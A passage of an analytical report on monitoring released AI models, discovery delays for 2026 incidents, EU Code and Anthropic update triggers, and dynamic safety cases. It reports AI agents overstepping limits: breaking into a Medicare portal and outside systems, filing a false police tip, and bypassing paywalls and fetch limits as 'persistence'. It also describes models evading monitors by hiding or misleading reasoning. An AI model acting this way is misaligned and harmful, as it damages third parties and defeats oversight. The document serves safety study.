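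A stronger model next reads a sample of summaries from each group and some from just outside it, then writes a title and description that distinguish the group. The system discards groups that come from too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from "software development" and work down to particular tasks.

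To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated about 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In a million real conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Clio also found less expected uses, such as interpreting dreams and running games of Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio revealed a group of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, which is close to the kind of discovery a hazard list needs. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have passed them all. Together they were coordinated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A flood of trivial flaw reports would show much the same pattern.

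New hazards usually start with a handful of people, and the method is weakest at detecting such rare uses. *k*-means tends to absorb a few unusual conversations into a larger neighbouring group, and if they do form their own group, the privacy rule discards it for having too few users. Lowering the minimum would reveal rare uses but also expose the people behind them. If the opening question is about what the user wanted, the summary leaves out anything an agent did on its own initiative, so analysts looking for misbehaving agents have to ask about the agent's actions instead.

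### How long discovery took in 2026

Several incidents of 2026 make it possible to measure the delay between an event and its discovery.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | 18 July | No date given | 7 October | 9 October |
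| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent running without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It e-mailed the report to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later.

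The false tip took almost as long. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form for tips. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so it did little practical harm, but the police also had no reason to ask where it came from.

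The other two rows concern hacking exercises in which Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The records had been there since April, so a search could have found incidents earlier.

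Anthropic looked because of an accident at OpenAI, which disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack also prompted the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare case, according to OpenAI's account in Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Without the attack, the delays in the table might have been much longer.

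Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. The table probably understates typical delays, because it includes only incidents that somebody eventually found.

Even a thorough search can miss incidents. In Anthropic's July review, the AI agents that picked out the relevant runs overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August, while gathering records for the evaluators at METR, and found the January incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

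Even after an event is found, it can be unclear which hazard it belongs to. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. But by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under the July explanation, the hazard list needs an entry about misconfigured test environments, whereas under the September one it needs an entry about models that attack real systems despite signs that the systems are real, which could also happen in a correctly configured environment.

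### Which of these hazards Anthropic had named

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considered much less severe than the intrusions. They fall into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
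- It got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It got round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Fortune, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

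Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, but none specific to any of the four groups. However, one of the company's monitoring categories, "restriction circumvention", clearly covers the last two groups and arguably the first. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, notes on the document that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model, lists this category among the behaviours that Anthropic had already found through monitoring, in under 0.01% of the model's outputs. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases in a million outputs.

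The false tip fits badly because the police had put the form online for anyone to use. The model had no barrier to get past, so a monitor looking for circumvention could easily have ignored it. Anthropic had named a way in which its models misbehave, but a hazard list also needs to include the losses that can follow. An entry such as "The system gives false information to a public authority" would have covered the police form, however the model came to fill it in. To write that entry, someone would have had to realize that a test of web browsing could affect investigators and victims' families.

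The earlier intrusions show a similar gap in testing. Anthropic had already described milder forms of recklessness, but its pre-release tests did not reveal anything this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain.

### Where monitoring sees little

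Most of the methods in Measure 3.5 produce little information about open-weight models, because the developer receives no logs from copies that other people run. The developer can count downloads, read forums and follow incident reports, but otherwise it depends on outsiders to publish what they find.

Similar gaps exist for models whose weights are secret. A cloud company may run the model for its own customers, and some businesses have contracts under which the developer stores none of their conversations. The company that operates the product may have good logs but lack the developer's hazard list for the underlying model, and the developer has no logs. Unless they exchange information, neither can reliably recognise a new hazard.

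Internal use is a less obvious blind spot, since the developer owns all the records. Yet every incident in the table happened during a developer's own testing or research. No customer was present to complain, and the models often ran without the safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three intrusions it disclosed in July, which happened in internal runs with less protection than customers' runs had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since added to stop such actions in real time.

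Monitoring also gets harder when a model's reasoning is no longer visible. An action can look ordinary by itself, so investigators read what the model wrote beforehand to learn its purpose. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models solve a growing number of hard problems without writing down their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to do so. In simulated escape attempts, newer models got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

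Visible reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the July incidents, the monitors that read the models' reasoning missed the incident involving Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. A monitor that compares the reasoning with independent evidence, such as a record of network connections, would be less likely to be misled.

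### False alarms and privacy

Even an accurate monitor raises many false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and its wider search had 9.2 million flagged transcripts to review. If a reviewer wrongly raised the alarm on one harmless transcript in 1,000, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms for seven real cases. People who read these alarms will soon expect each new one to be false. A second check helps if it uses different evidence, since a reviewer that looks for the same signs will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

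In an open-ended search, it is unclear what counts as a false alarm. Most unusual conversations are harmless. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's groups with the output of Anthropic's existing classifiers and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. If the company restricted every unfamiliar use, it would mostly penalize customers for harmless new uses. When a search finds something unexpected, it is usually sensible to have someone read more examples before changing any safeguard.

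Reading more examples reduces users' privacy, because people tell AI models about illnesses, legal troubles and their employers' secrets. The EU Code suggests privacy-preserving logs and analysis of *metadata*, such as the time and length of a session, but reviewers could not use metadata to tell a true police tip from a false one.

Deciding how long to keep records is harder. The Code warns that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. In August, Anthropic was able to find an event from January because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If a company deletes customers' conversations after 30 days, later reviews can't include them. Keeping everything would solve this problem, but someone could steal the archive. A compromise is to keep records of internal tests for years, since they contain little about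 customers, and to keep customers' conversations only briefly unless they are flagged.

### What a quiet period shows

Suppose a company reviews *n* sessions and finds no harmful event. If each session independently has probability *p* of containing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

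For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After *n* independent uses without an event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

The coding agent's monitoring program reviews one in 20 sessions, so if customers run a million sessions a year, it reviews 50,000. A year without an alarm puts an upper bound on the intrusion rate of 3/50,000, or 0.006%, which still allows up to 60 intrusions among the million sessions.

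This assumes that the program recognises every intrusion it sees. If it recognises only a share *s*, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). At *s* = 0.5, up to 120 intrusions are possible. For a hazard that nobody has thought of, *s* may be close to zero, so the quiet year provides almost no bound.

The bound also holds only if the sessions are independent. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents were repetitions of the same exercise, and all four attacked the same company. A million runs of a few hundred exercises may therefore provide little more information than a few hundred observations. The bound applies to the period in which the company collected the data, and a new scaffold can abruptly change *p*.

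Anthropic's July review shows how far off the calculation can be. On 22 July, the day before the review began, the company knew of no intrusions in the 141,006 runs it was about to search, because nobody had yet looked for this kind of event. Someone who calculated correctly from zero known intrusions would have put the rate below one in 47,000. The runs already contained six intrusions, or one in 23,500, which is twice that limit.

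A developer can estimate *s* by planting artificial incidents in its logs and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test would have exposed the problem in July, because the reviewers would have caught none. It works only for incidents that someone can invent, so it can improve the estimate for listed hazards but can't provide one for unlisted hazards.

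## Deciding when the analysis must be redone

Monitoring produces a steady flow of information about a released model, and most of it doesn't affect the hazard analysis. A developer can't redo the analysis for every item. But if it waits until someone feels uneasy, the decision falls to people who would rather not find a problem. Developers therefore set *triggers*, which are dates, events or measurements that oblige someone to redo the analysis.

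### Dates, events and measurements

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because anyone can see whether a report due on 1 September exists. It also prompts a review when nobody has noticed anything, so it can catch slow changes that no single event would reveal. However, an entry that becomes wrong between dates can stay wrong until the next check. If improvements arrive at random, that is half the interval on average and the whole interval at worst. With checks every three months, the entry stays wrong for about 46 days on average and up to 92.

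Reviews triggered by events can respond faster than scheduled ones. A developer might reopen its analysis when it gives a model a new tool, when an incident occurs or when someone publishes a better scaffold, so it spends money only when it has a reason to. But someone has to hear of the event and recognize that it matters, which is easy for changes the developer makes itself and much harder for a scaffold that a stranger posts online.

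Measurements are the most suitable trigger for a hazard list, because entries often rest on an assumption about a score. The assumption in the invented coding-agent entry, for example, fails when the agent completes 10% of its intrusion exercises. But someone has to run the test before a score can cross a limit, so this trigger also needs a date or an event to start the test. The coding-agent entry combines all three, since the company runs the test every quarter and whenever the agent gets a new scaffold, and must redo the analysis if the score reaches 10%.

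### The rules in the EU Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also combines them. Under Measure 1.2, developers must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. These need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Developers choose when to run them and must justify the choice in their safety frameworks. They can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or *affordances*, meaning what the model's surroundings allow it to do.

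If these tests, the monitoring or an incident suggests a problem, the developer must widen its assessment or repeat the full process. The full process involves identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they are not. The developer may reuse earlier work that still applies. It must also complete the full process before release and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report.

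Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks. It gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance as invalidating its case has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more compute per answer.
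- The use of the model, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because they undermine the evaluations or greatly improve on their methods.

The example about incidents applies across companies, so an attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face can be enough reason for a competitor with a similar model to update its report.

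If a developer deliberately alters its model, it must finish the full process and the update before putting the altered version on the market. Otherwise, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for the update. It then normally has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update.

Measure 7.6 also requires a developer to update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Under Measure 1.3, the developer must review its safety framework every 12 months after releasing the model, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that staff aren't following it. This review covers the developer's procedures rather than the risks of one model. It must consider how the developer expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months and list every instance in which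 the developer departed from its framework. If the developer's triggers missed an important scaffold, the review should show why.

### When the six-monthly update lapses

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last one. This exception is circular, because the main reason for a regular update is to find out whether they have changed. A developer that has not retested its model has no evidence of a change and could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

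The lighter tests under Measure 1.2 can resolve the circularity only if testers keep improving their elicitation. Otherwise, unchanged scores will seem to justify skipping the update.

The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous. If it means everything that someone could get the model to do, then capabilities change only when the weights do, and a new scaffold just reveals them. The rest of Measure 7.6 weighs against this reading, since it counts additional tools and more compute per answer as changes, and a new scaffold often brings both. The EU Code also tells signatories to interpret its measures according to their purpose. The AI Office would therefore have good grounds to reject this reading, but a developer could adopt it for months before anyone objected.

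A developer could avoid the problem by running a new test with the best scaffold it can find before claiming the exception. It would still have to do the testing, but it wouldn't have to write a report.

The Code also waives the update if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. This spares the company from writing a long report about a model it is about to replace, but customers may go on using the old model for years. If newer models have displaced it from the developer's most capable, the six-monthly rule no longer applies to it. From then on, the developer has to update its report only if it becomes aware of specific grounds. (A final exception covers models that count as similarly safe to an accepted reference model, or safer.)

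### How company rules have changed

Anthropic has published its triggers since 2023 and has changed them several times.

| Version | Main triggers |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of some new models |

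Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval between evaluations after the first year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and said its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the short interval had also pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Hurried elicitation can make a score misleadingly low, but a longer interval gives outsiders more time to find something the testers missed. A company can address both problems by running quick tests often and thorough ones less often, as the EU Code requires.

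Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the six-month rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, and better prompts and scaffolds counted as elicitation. Anthropic had no way of measuring how much these techniques added, so it measured them in calendar time. A scaffold that doubled a model's success rate in a week would not have shortened the six months, though the executive responsible for the policy could choose to order a full assessment at any time. Once the trigger was reached, the company aimed to finish testing and make its decision within about a month. Testers also had to forecast how much further training and elicitation might raise the results before the next round, which was sensible because a longer interval needs a wider safety margin.

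Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. This goes further than the EU Code's six-monthly rule in that older models stay in the report. The policy calls for capability evaluation results for every model in the report but doesn't say they must be new, so a new report may contain no new measurements.

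Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those models, and it then has 30 days to publish. A new scaffold for a model already on sale meets neither condition, however much capability it adds. The company can still publish more than the policy requires. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would issue more frequent separate reports on its models' behaviour, and it gave the same interval of three to six months for Risk Reports.

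Other developers have chosen different numbers. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies began with factors of two, four and six for the same quantity, which suggests that none of them had a firm basis for its number. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. This event trigger applies to released models, but only when OpenAI makes the change.

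### What a report on schedule can miss

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. Since version 3.4, the policy has allowed a gap of up to 30 days so that staff can check a report thoroughly without having to add last-minute developments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

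The same report disclosed a failure that an earlier one had not caught. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February 2026 report while the classifiers were still not running there, and it has since downgraded that report's verdict.

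A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer and could not set off an event trigger. When Anthropic later had a model read everything the contractors had written, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards, which left 62, so the practical harm may have been small. A calendar trigger only makes people write down what they know on that date. The February review would have exposed this gap if it had tested whether each safeguard was running.

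*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the rewritten policy by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports for making the company more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### How long one entry stays wrong

The coding-agent entry can illustrate the timing under these rules. Suppose the company releases the agent on 1 March, when it completes 4% of the intrusion exercises. On the morning of 1 June, the testers finish their regular check with their usual scaffold and measure 4% again. That afternoon, someone outside the company publishes a scaffold with which the agent completes 15%. The entry's assumption is now false, but it stays in the hazard list until a test reveals the error.

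Suppose also that the testers learn of the scaffold after a week and need another week to install it and run the exercises. They could hardly go faster, because a single attempt at the full token limit can take almost six days. For the calendar rules, the table assumes that they test with the new scaffold and finish on the due date.

| Rule | Company finds out | Days wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on hearing of a better scaffold (the entry's own rule) | 15 June | 14 |
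| Automated tests every month | 1 July | 30 |
| Full check every three months | 1 September | 92 |
| Six-monthly update under the EU Code | 1 September | 92 |
| Six months of elicitation, then a month of testing (Anthropic, 2025) | 1 October | 122 |
| Report every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026), worst case | 30 December | 212 |
| Yearly framework review under the EU Code | 1 March | 273 |
| Fourfold rise in effective compute | Never | No limit |

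The three-month and six-month rules give the same result only because the scaffold appeared just after a check. Averaged over all the dates it could have appeared, the three-month rule would leave the entry wrong for 46 days and the six-month rule for about 92.

The worst case under Anthropic's current rule arises because a report can describe models as they were before its publication date. If the company published a report on 30 June that described its models as of 31 May, the report could omit the scaffold, and the next one would not be due until 30 December. With better timing, a report in early July could include it. The table uses only the intervals from Anthropic's policy, which covers catastrophic risks and would not require a company to report on an entry like this one.

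The compute trigger never prompts a new analysis of this model, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training and nobody has trained the model further. The trigger is useful only for deciding when to test a new model.

The table leaves out the five grounds in Measure 7.6 because they set no fixed number of days. The scaffold could fall under several of them, most clearly if the company had listed such a scaffold as a condition. But the time allowed for the update starts only when the company becomes aware of the grounds. Careful testers would know by 15 June, but a company that never looked for scaffolds might not find out until September, or later if it claimed the agent's capabilities had not changed and skipped the update.

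If customers run a million sessions a year, they run about 38,000 in 14 days and 252,000 in 92 days. The monitoring program reviews only one session in 20.

### Periodic safety reports for medicines

Medicines also reach the market before anyone knows everything they can do. In the EU, companies that sell them send regulators *periodic safety update reports*, which weigh a product's benefits against its risks using the evidence so far. By default, Directive 2001/83/EC requires a report every six months until sales begin and for the first two years of sales, then every year for two years, and then every three years. Regulators can set a different schedule for a particular substance or demand a report immediately.

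Late discoveries are common enough to justify this effort. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and safety announcements by the regulator. They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the medicines (32%). Only three were withdrawals. In most cases the regulator changed what doctors and patients were told about the medicine.

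The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. By then, a medicine on the EU's default schedule would just have moved to one report every three years. The comparison is loose, because the study covers American approvals and regulators also receive reports of individual side effects continuously. Still, it suggests that a first two years without an event is weak evidence of safety. Events were also more frequent among medicines the regulator approved close to its deadline. This fits Anthropic's concern about rushed testing, although a correlation can't show that haste was the cause.

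Unlike reports on medicines, reports on AI models should return to short intervals after every large change instead of becoming less frequent with age. A tablet sold in its tenth year has the same ingredients as one sold in its first, so each year of use adds evidence about the same product, and regulators can reasonably ask for reports less often. A new scaffold makes an AI model part of a different system, and years of earlier use may reveal little about that system.

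Most medicines also stay on sale for many years, whereas developers often replace their leading AI models within months, so a safety problem that took four years to emerge would usually concern a model few people still used. Open-weight models are an exception, because copies remain in circulation. New ways of using a medicine tend to spread slowly, through doctors and journals, while anyone can download a scaffold the day it appears. For these reasons, the 32% figure is not an estimate of how many AI models will turn out to have unlisted hazards.

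### The cost of too many triggers

Testing the agent every day would minimize delay, but each full check costs the company up to $50,000 and takes time that the people running it could spend improving their elicitation.

A simple formula shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *I* the number of days between checks, *λ* the average number of invalidating discoveries per day, and *h* the harm done on each day that the entry is wrong. Since a discovery goes unnoticed for *I*/2 days on average, the expected cost per day is about

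*c*/*I* + *λhI*/2

This is lowest when

*I* = √(2*c*/(*λh*))

If one invalidating discovery occurs each year and a day of error costs about $4,400, checking every three months is cheapest. If such discoveries became four times as frequent, the company should halve the interval. The formula is not suited to catastrophic losses, because nobody can estimate their cost per day with any confidence. It can still be used to work out the cost of error that a schedule implies. A company that tests once a year under the original conditions is acting as if a day of error cost only about $270.

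Event triggers can be even more expensive, because most new scaffolds add nothing. If the testers hear of 100 possible improvements a year and run a full check on each, they spend $5 million. A cheap screening test would reduce that cost, but it is easy to make the test too cheap.

Suppose the testers try each scaffold once on 20 of the exercises, at a cost of up to $1,000, and run a full check if the agent completes at least two. Suppose also that a single attempt succeeds 4% of the time with a useless scaffold and 15% of the time with a good one. If the attempts are independent, about 19% of the useless scaffolds will pass the screen by luck, and 18% of the good ones will fail it. The needless full checks bring the yearly bill to about $1.05 million. If the testers instead try each scaffold once on all 100 exercises and require nine successes, each screening costs $5,000, but the two error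 rates fall to about 2% and 3%, and the yearly bill falls to about $600,000.

Too many triggers also tire people. The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to thezvi, and few outsiders will read a document that long every few months. If most updates show no change, reviewers will start to skim them and may miss an important one. A short notice listing the entry, its old and new scores, and the decision would be more useful between full reports.

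### Deciding what is material

Most of the Code's five grounds depend on the word "materially", and Anthropic's off-cycle rules depend on "significantly". Neither sets a numerical threshold, so the developer has to decide whether a change is large enough.

There are good reasons to leave room for judgement. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or trigger stronger safeguards too early. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. A precise number can miss important changes too. Anthropic's old threshold was a fourfold increase in effective compute, but a scaffold could transform what a released model can do without changing its effective compute.

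But judgement is hard to check from outside, as a dispute over Anthropic's August report shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. However, METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Low risk doesn't rule this out, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR had access to a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, which few outsiders will ever have. Its review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July date that the report covers.

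Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research on 8 July, a week before that date. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and admits that it has been difficult to define in measurable terms. The change may well be an improvement, but it came so close to the assessment that readers have trouble telling whether it was made for convenience.

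thezvi expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. He argues that they should honour the threshold in the harmless cases too, because companies in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a result should not count. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing one in response to a pending event.

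A developer can keep using its judgement and still make that judgement easier to examine. Where it has a test, it can set a numerical limit, as the coding-agent entry does with its 10% limit, and apply any later change to that limit only from the next assessment. For changes that no test covers, it can record every decision not to redo the analysis, with the reasons and the name of the person who decided. It should also log the date someone first reported the change. The Code's deadline for updates and Anthropic's 30 days both start only when the company knows or has determined something, so without that date nobody can tell how long the company took to decide.

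## Revising the constraints and limiting the released model

When testers of the hypothetical coding agent measure 15% on 15 June, the agent is still on sale with the safeguards the company chose when it scored 4%. A proper analysis takes weeks, so the company has to limit the agent first and analyse it afterwards. The company must also find everything else that depended on the old figure.

### From a failed assumption to a new constraint

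Within a day, as the entry requires, the head of safety limits the agent to approved internet addresses and has the monitoring program review every session. At a million sessions a year, the program now reviews about 2,740 a day instead of 137. If it wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000, staff now get nearly three false alarms a day instead of about one a week.

The company should act even if the product team objects that 15 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 9%, which is below the limit. The company chose that limit before anyone had an interest in the result. If further testing shows that the first result was a fluke, customers will have lost some days of full internet access.

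These measures protect only future sessions. Customers ran about 38,000 sessions between 1 and 15 June, and the program reviewed about 1,900 of them. If the company still has the logs, it should run the program on the other 36,000.

Staff then trace which other entries relied on the intrusion score. Suppose one entry permits the company's researchers to run the agent on the office network, on the assumption that it is too poor at hacking to reach other machines there. That entry no longer holds either, though it has nothing to do with customers. The scenario in which the agent uses a password it found in a file did not rely on the score, so it stays as it was. Tracing takes minutes if every assumption is numbered and the entries cite those numbers. Otherwise someone has to reread the whole list.

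The analysts can now repeat the last two steps of STPA for the affected commands only. One of these is the monitoring program's command to stop a session. If the program reads each session only after it has ended, the command may now come too late. This hardly mattered at release, because an intrusion would almost always have failed. Reviewing every session would detect more intrusions but wouldn't prevent any. The analysts also repeat the tests for other entries with the new scaffold, because it may have improved abilities besides hacking.

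The company keeps the entry's main constraint but changes the more detailed constraints below it. It stops relying on the agent's lack of ability and limits the agent's permissions instead, using a network filter installed outside the agent. The filter lets the agent contact only addresses that the customer has proved it controls and a list of read-only sites with documentation and program libraries. The list excludes sites that accept uploads, because the agent could use them to pass on stolen data.

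Before relying on the filter, the testers rerun the exercises with the best scaffold and with the targets outside the permitted addresses. If none of 1,000 attempts reaches a target, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, though the true bound is somewhat higher because repeated attempts at one exercise are not independent. The testers also check that the filter is running on every route to the agent. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for about eleven months, and testing their accuracy would not have revealed that. The testers also try ordinary customer tasks, because if the filter blocks too many of them, people will soon add exceptions to it.

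| Field | At release | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | With the best known scaffold, the agent completes under 10% of the exercises. | The agent cannot send traffic past the filter or through a listed site to anyone else's computer. |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, review of one session in 20, access to any address | Refusal training, review of every session while it runs, access only to permitted addresses |
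| Indicator | Share of exercises completed | Any attempt that reaches a target outside the permitted addresses. Testers also keep recording the old score. |
| Response | Limit the agent to approved addresses within a day. | Cut off its network access within an hour. |
| Reason for the change | None | A scaffold published on 1 June raised the score from 4% to 15%. Testers heard of it on 8 June and finished measuring on 15 June. |

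The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* similarly requires a changelog for each update to a Model Report or safety framework, with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the developer changed the document. The developer should also record the options it rejected. If someone proposed raising the limit from 10% to 20%, a later reviewer will want to know who proposed it and why the head of safety refused.

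### Safety arguments linked to live measurements

Tracing by hand gets slow when hundreds of claims depend on one another. Engineers in several industries already record these dependencies in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The top claim for the coding agent might be that the risk of intrusion is acceptable. That claim could depend on two others, that intrusions almost always fail and that monitoring catches enough of the ones that succeed, and test results would support each of these.

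A conventional safety case describes the system at the time of approval. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed a *dynamic safety case*, which engineers keep current throughout the system's life, and illustrated it with an example from aviation. Software connects the claims in the case to measurements through indicators. Each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold, and the period or number of events over which to measure the metric. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software marks the claim as unsupported, along with the higher-level claims that depend on it.

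For the coding agent, the 15% result would remove the support for "intrusions almost always fail" and therefore for the top claim, but not for the claim about monitoring. The company could no longer give its original reason for the release, although the top claim might still be true, since the risk might be acceptable for a reason nobody has written down.

Choosing the threshold is easier when engineers can calculate it from a safety target. Jaradat and Punnekkat do this for automated factory vehicles in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*. They start with the highest acceptable probability that a vehicle fails to detect obstacles, then calculate how often each component could fail without exceeding it. Each critical component gets a "contract" that records its assumed failure rate, the highest tolerable rate, and the parts of the analysis and safety argument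 that rely on it, so engineers know what to revisit if the observed rate exceeds the tolerable one. The contract for the control system assumes a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹³ and tolerates up to 3.41 × 10⁻¹², about 8.5 times as much. Nobody can yet calculate the coding agent's 10% limit this way, because no accepted formula connects scores on practice exercises with the probability of real intrusions.

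Parts of this technology exist. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a prototype in AdvoCATE, a tool the two work on at NASA's Ames Research Center. The prototype imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators, and shows in green or red whether each is within its limit. It uses single estimates and ignores their uncertainty, and the paper's method does not yet cover replacing one safeguard with another. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* presents another tool, which updates the status of claims as new evidence arrives.

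People have less experience using such tools on real systems. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a December 2025 study of robots that work alongside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues wrote that practical applications "remain scarce". Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI models are still a proposal, made by Cârlan and colleagues in 2024.

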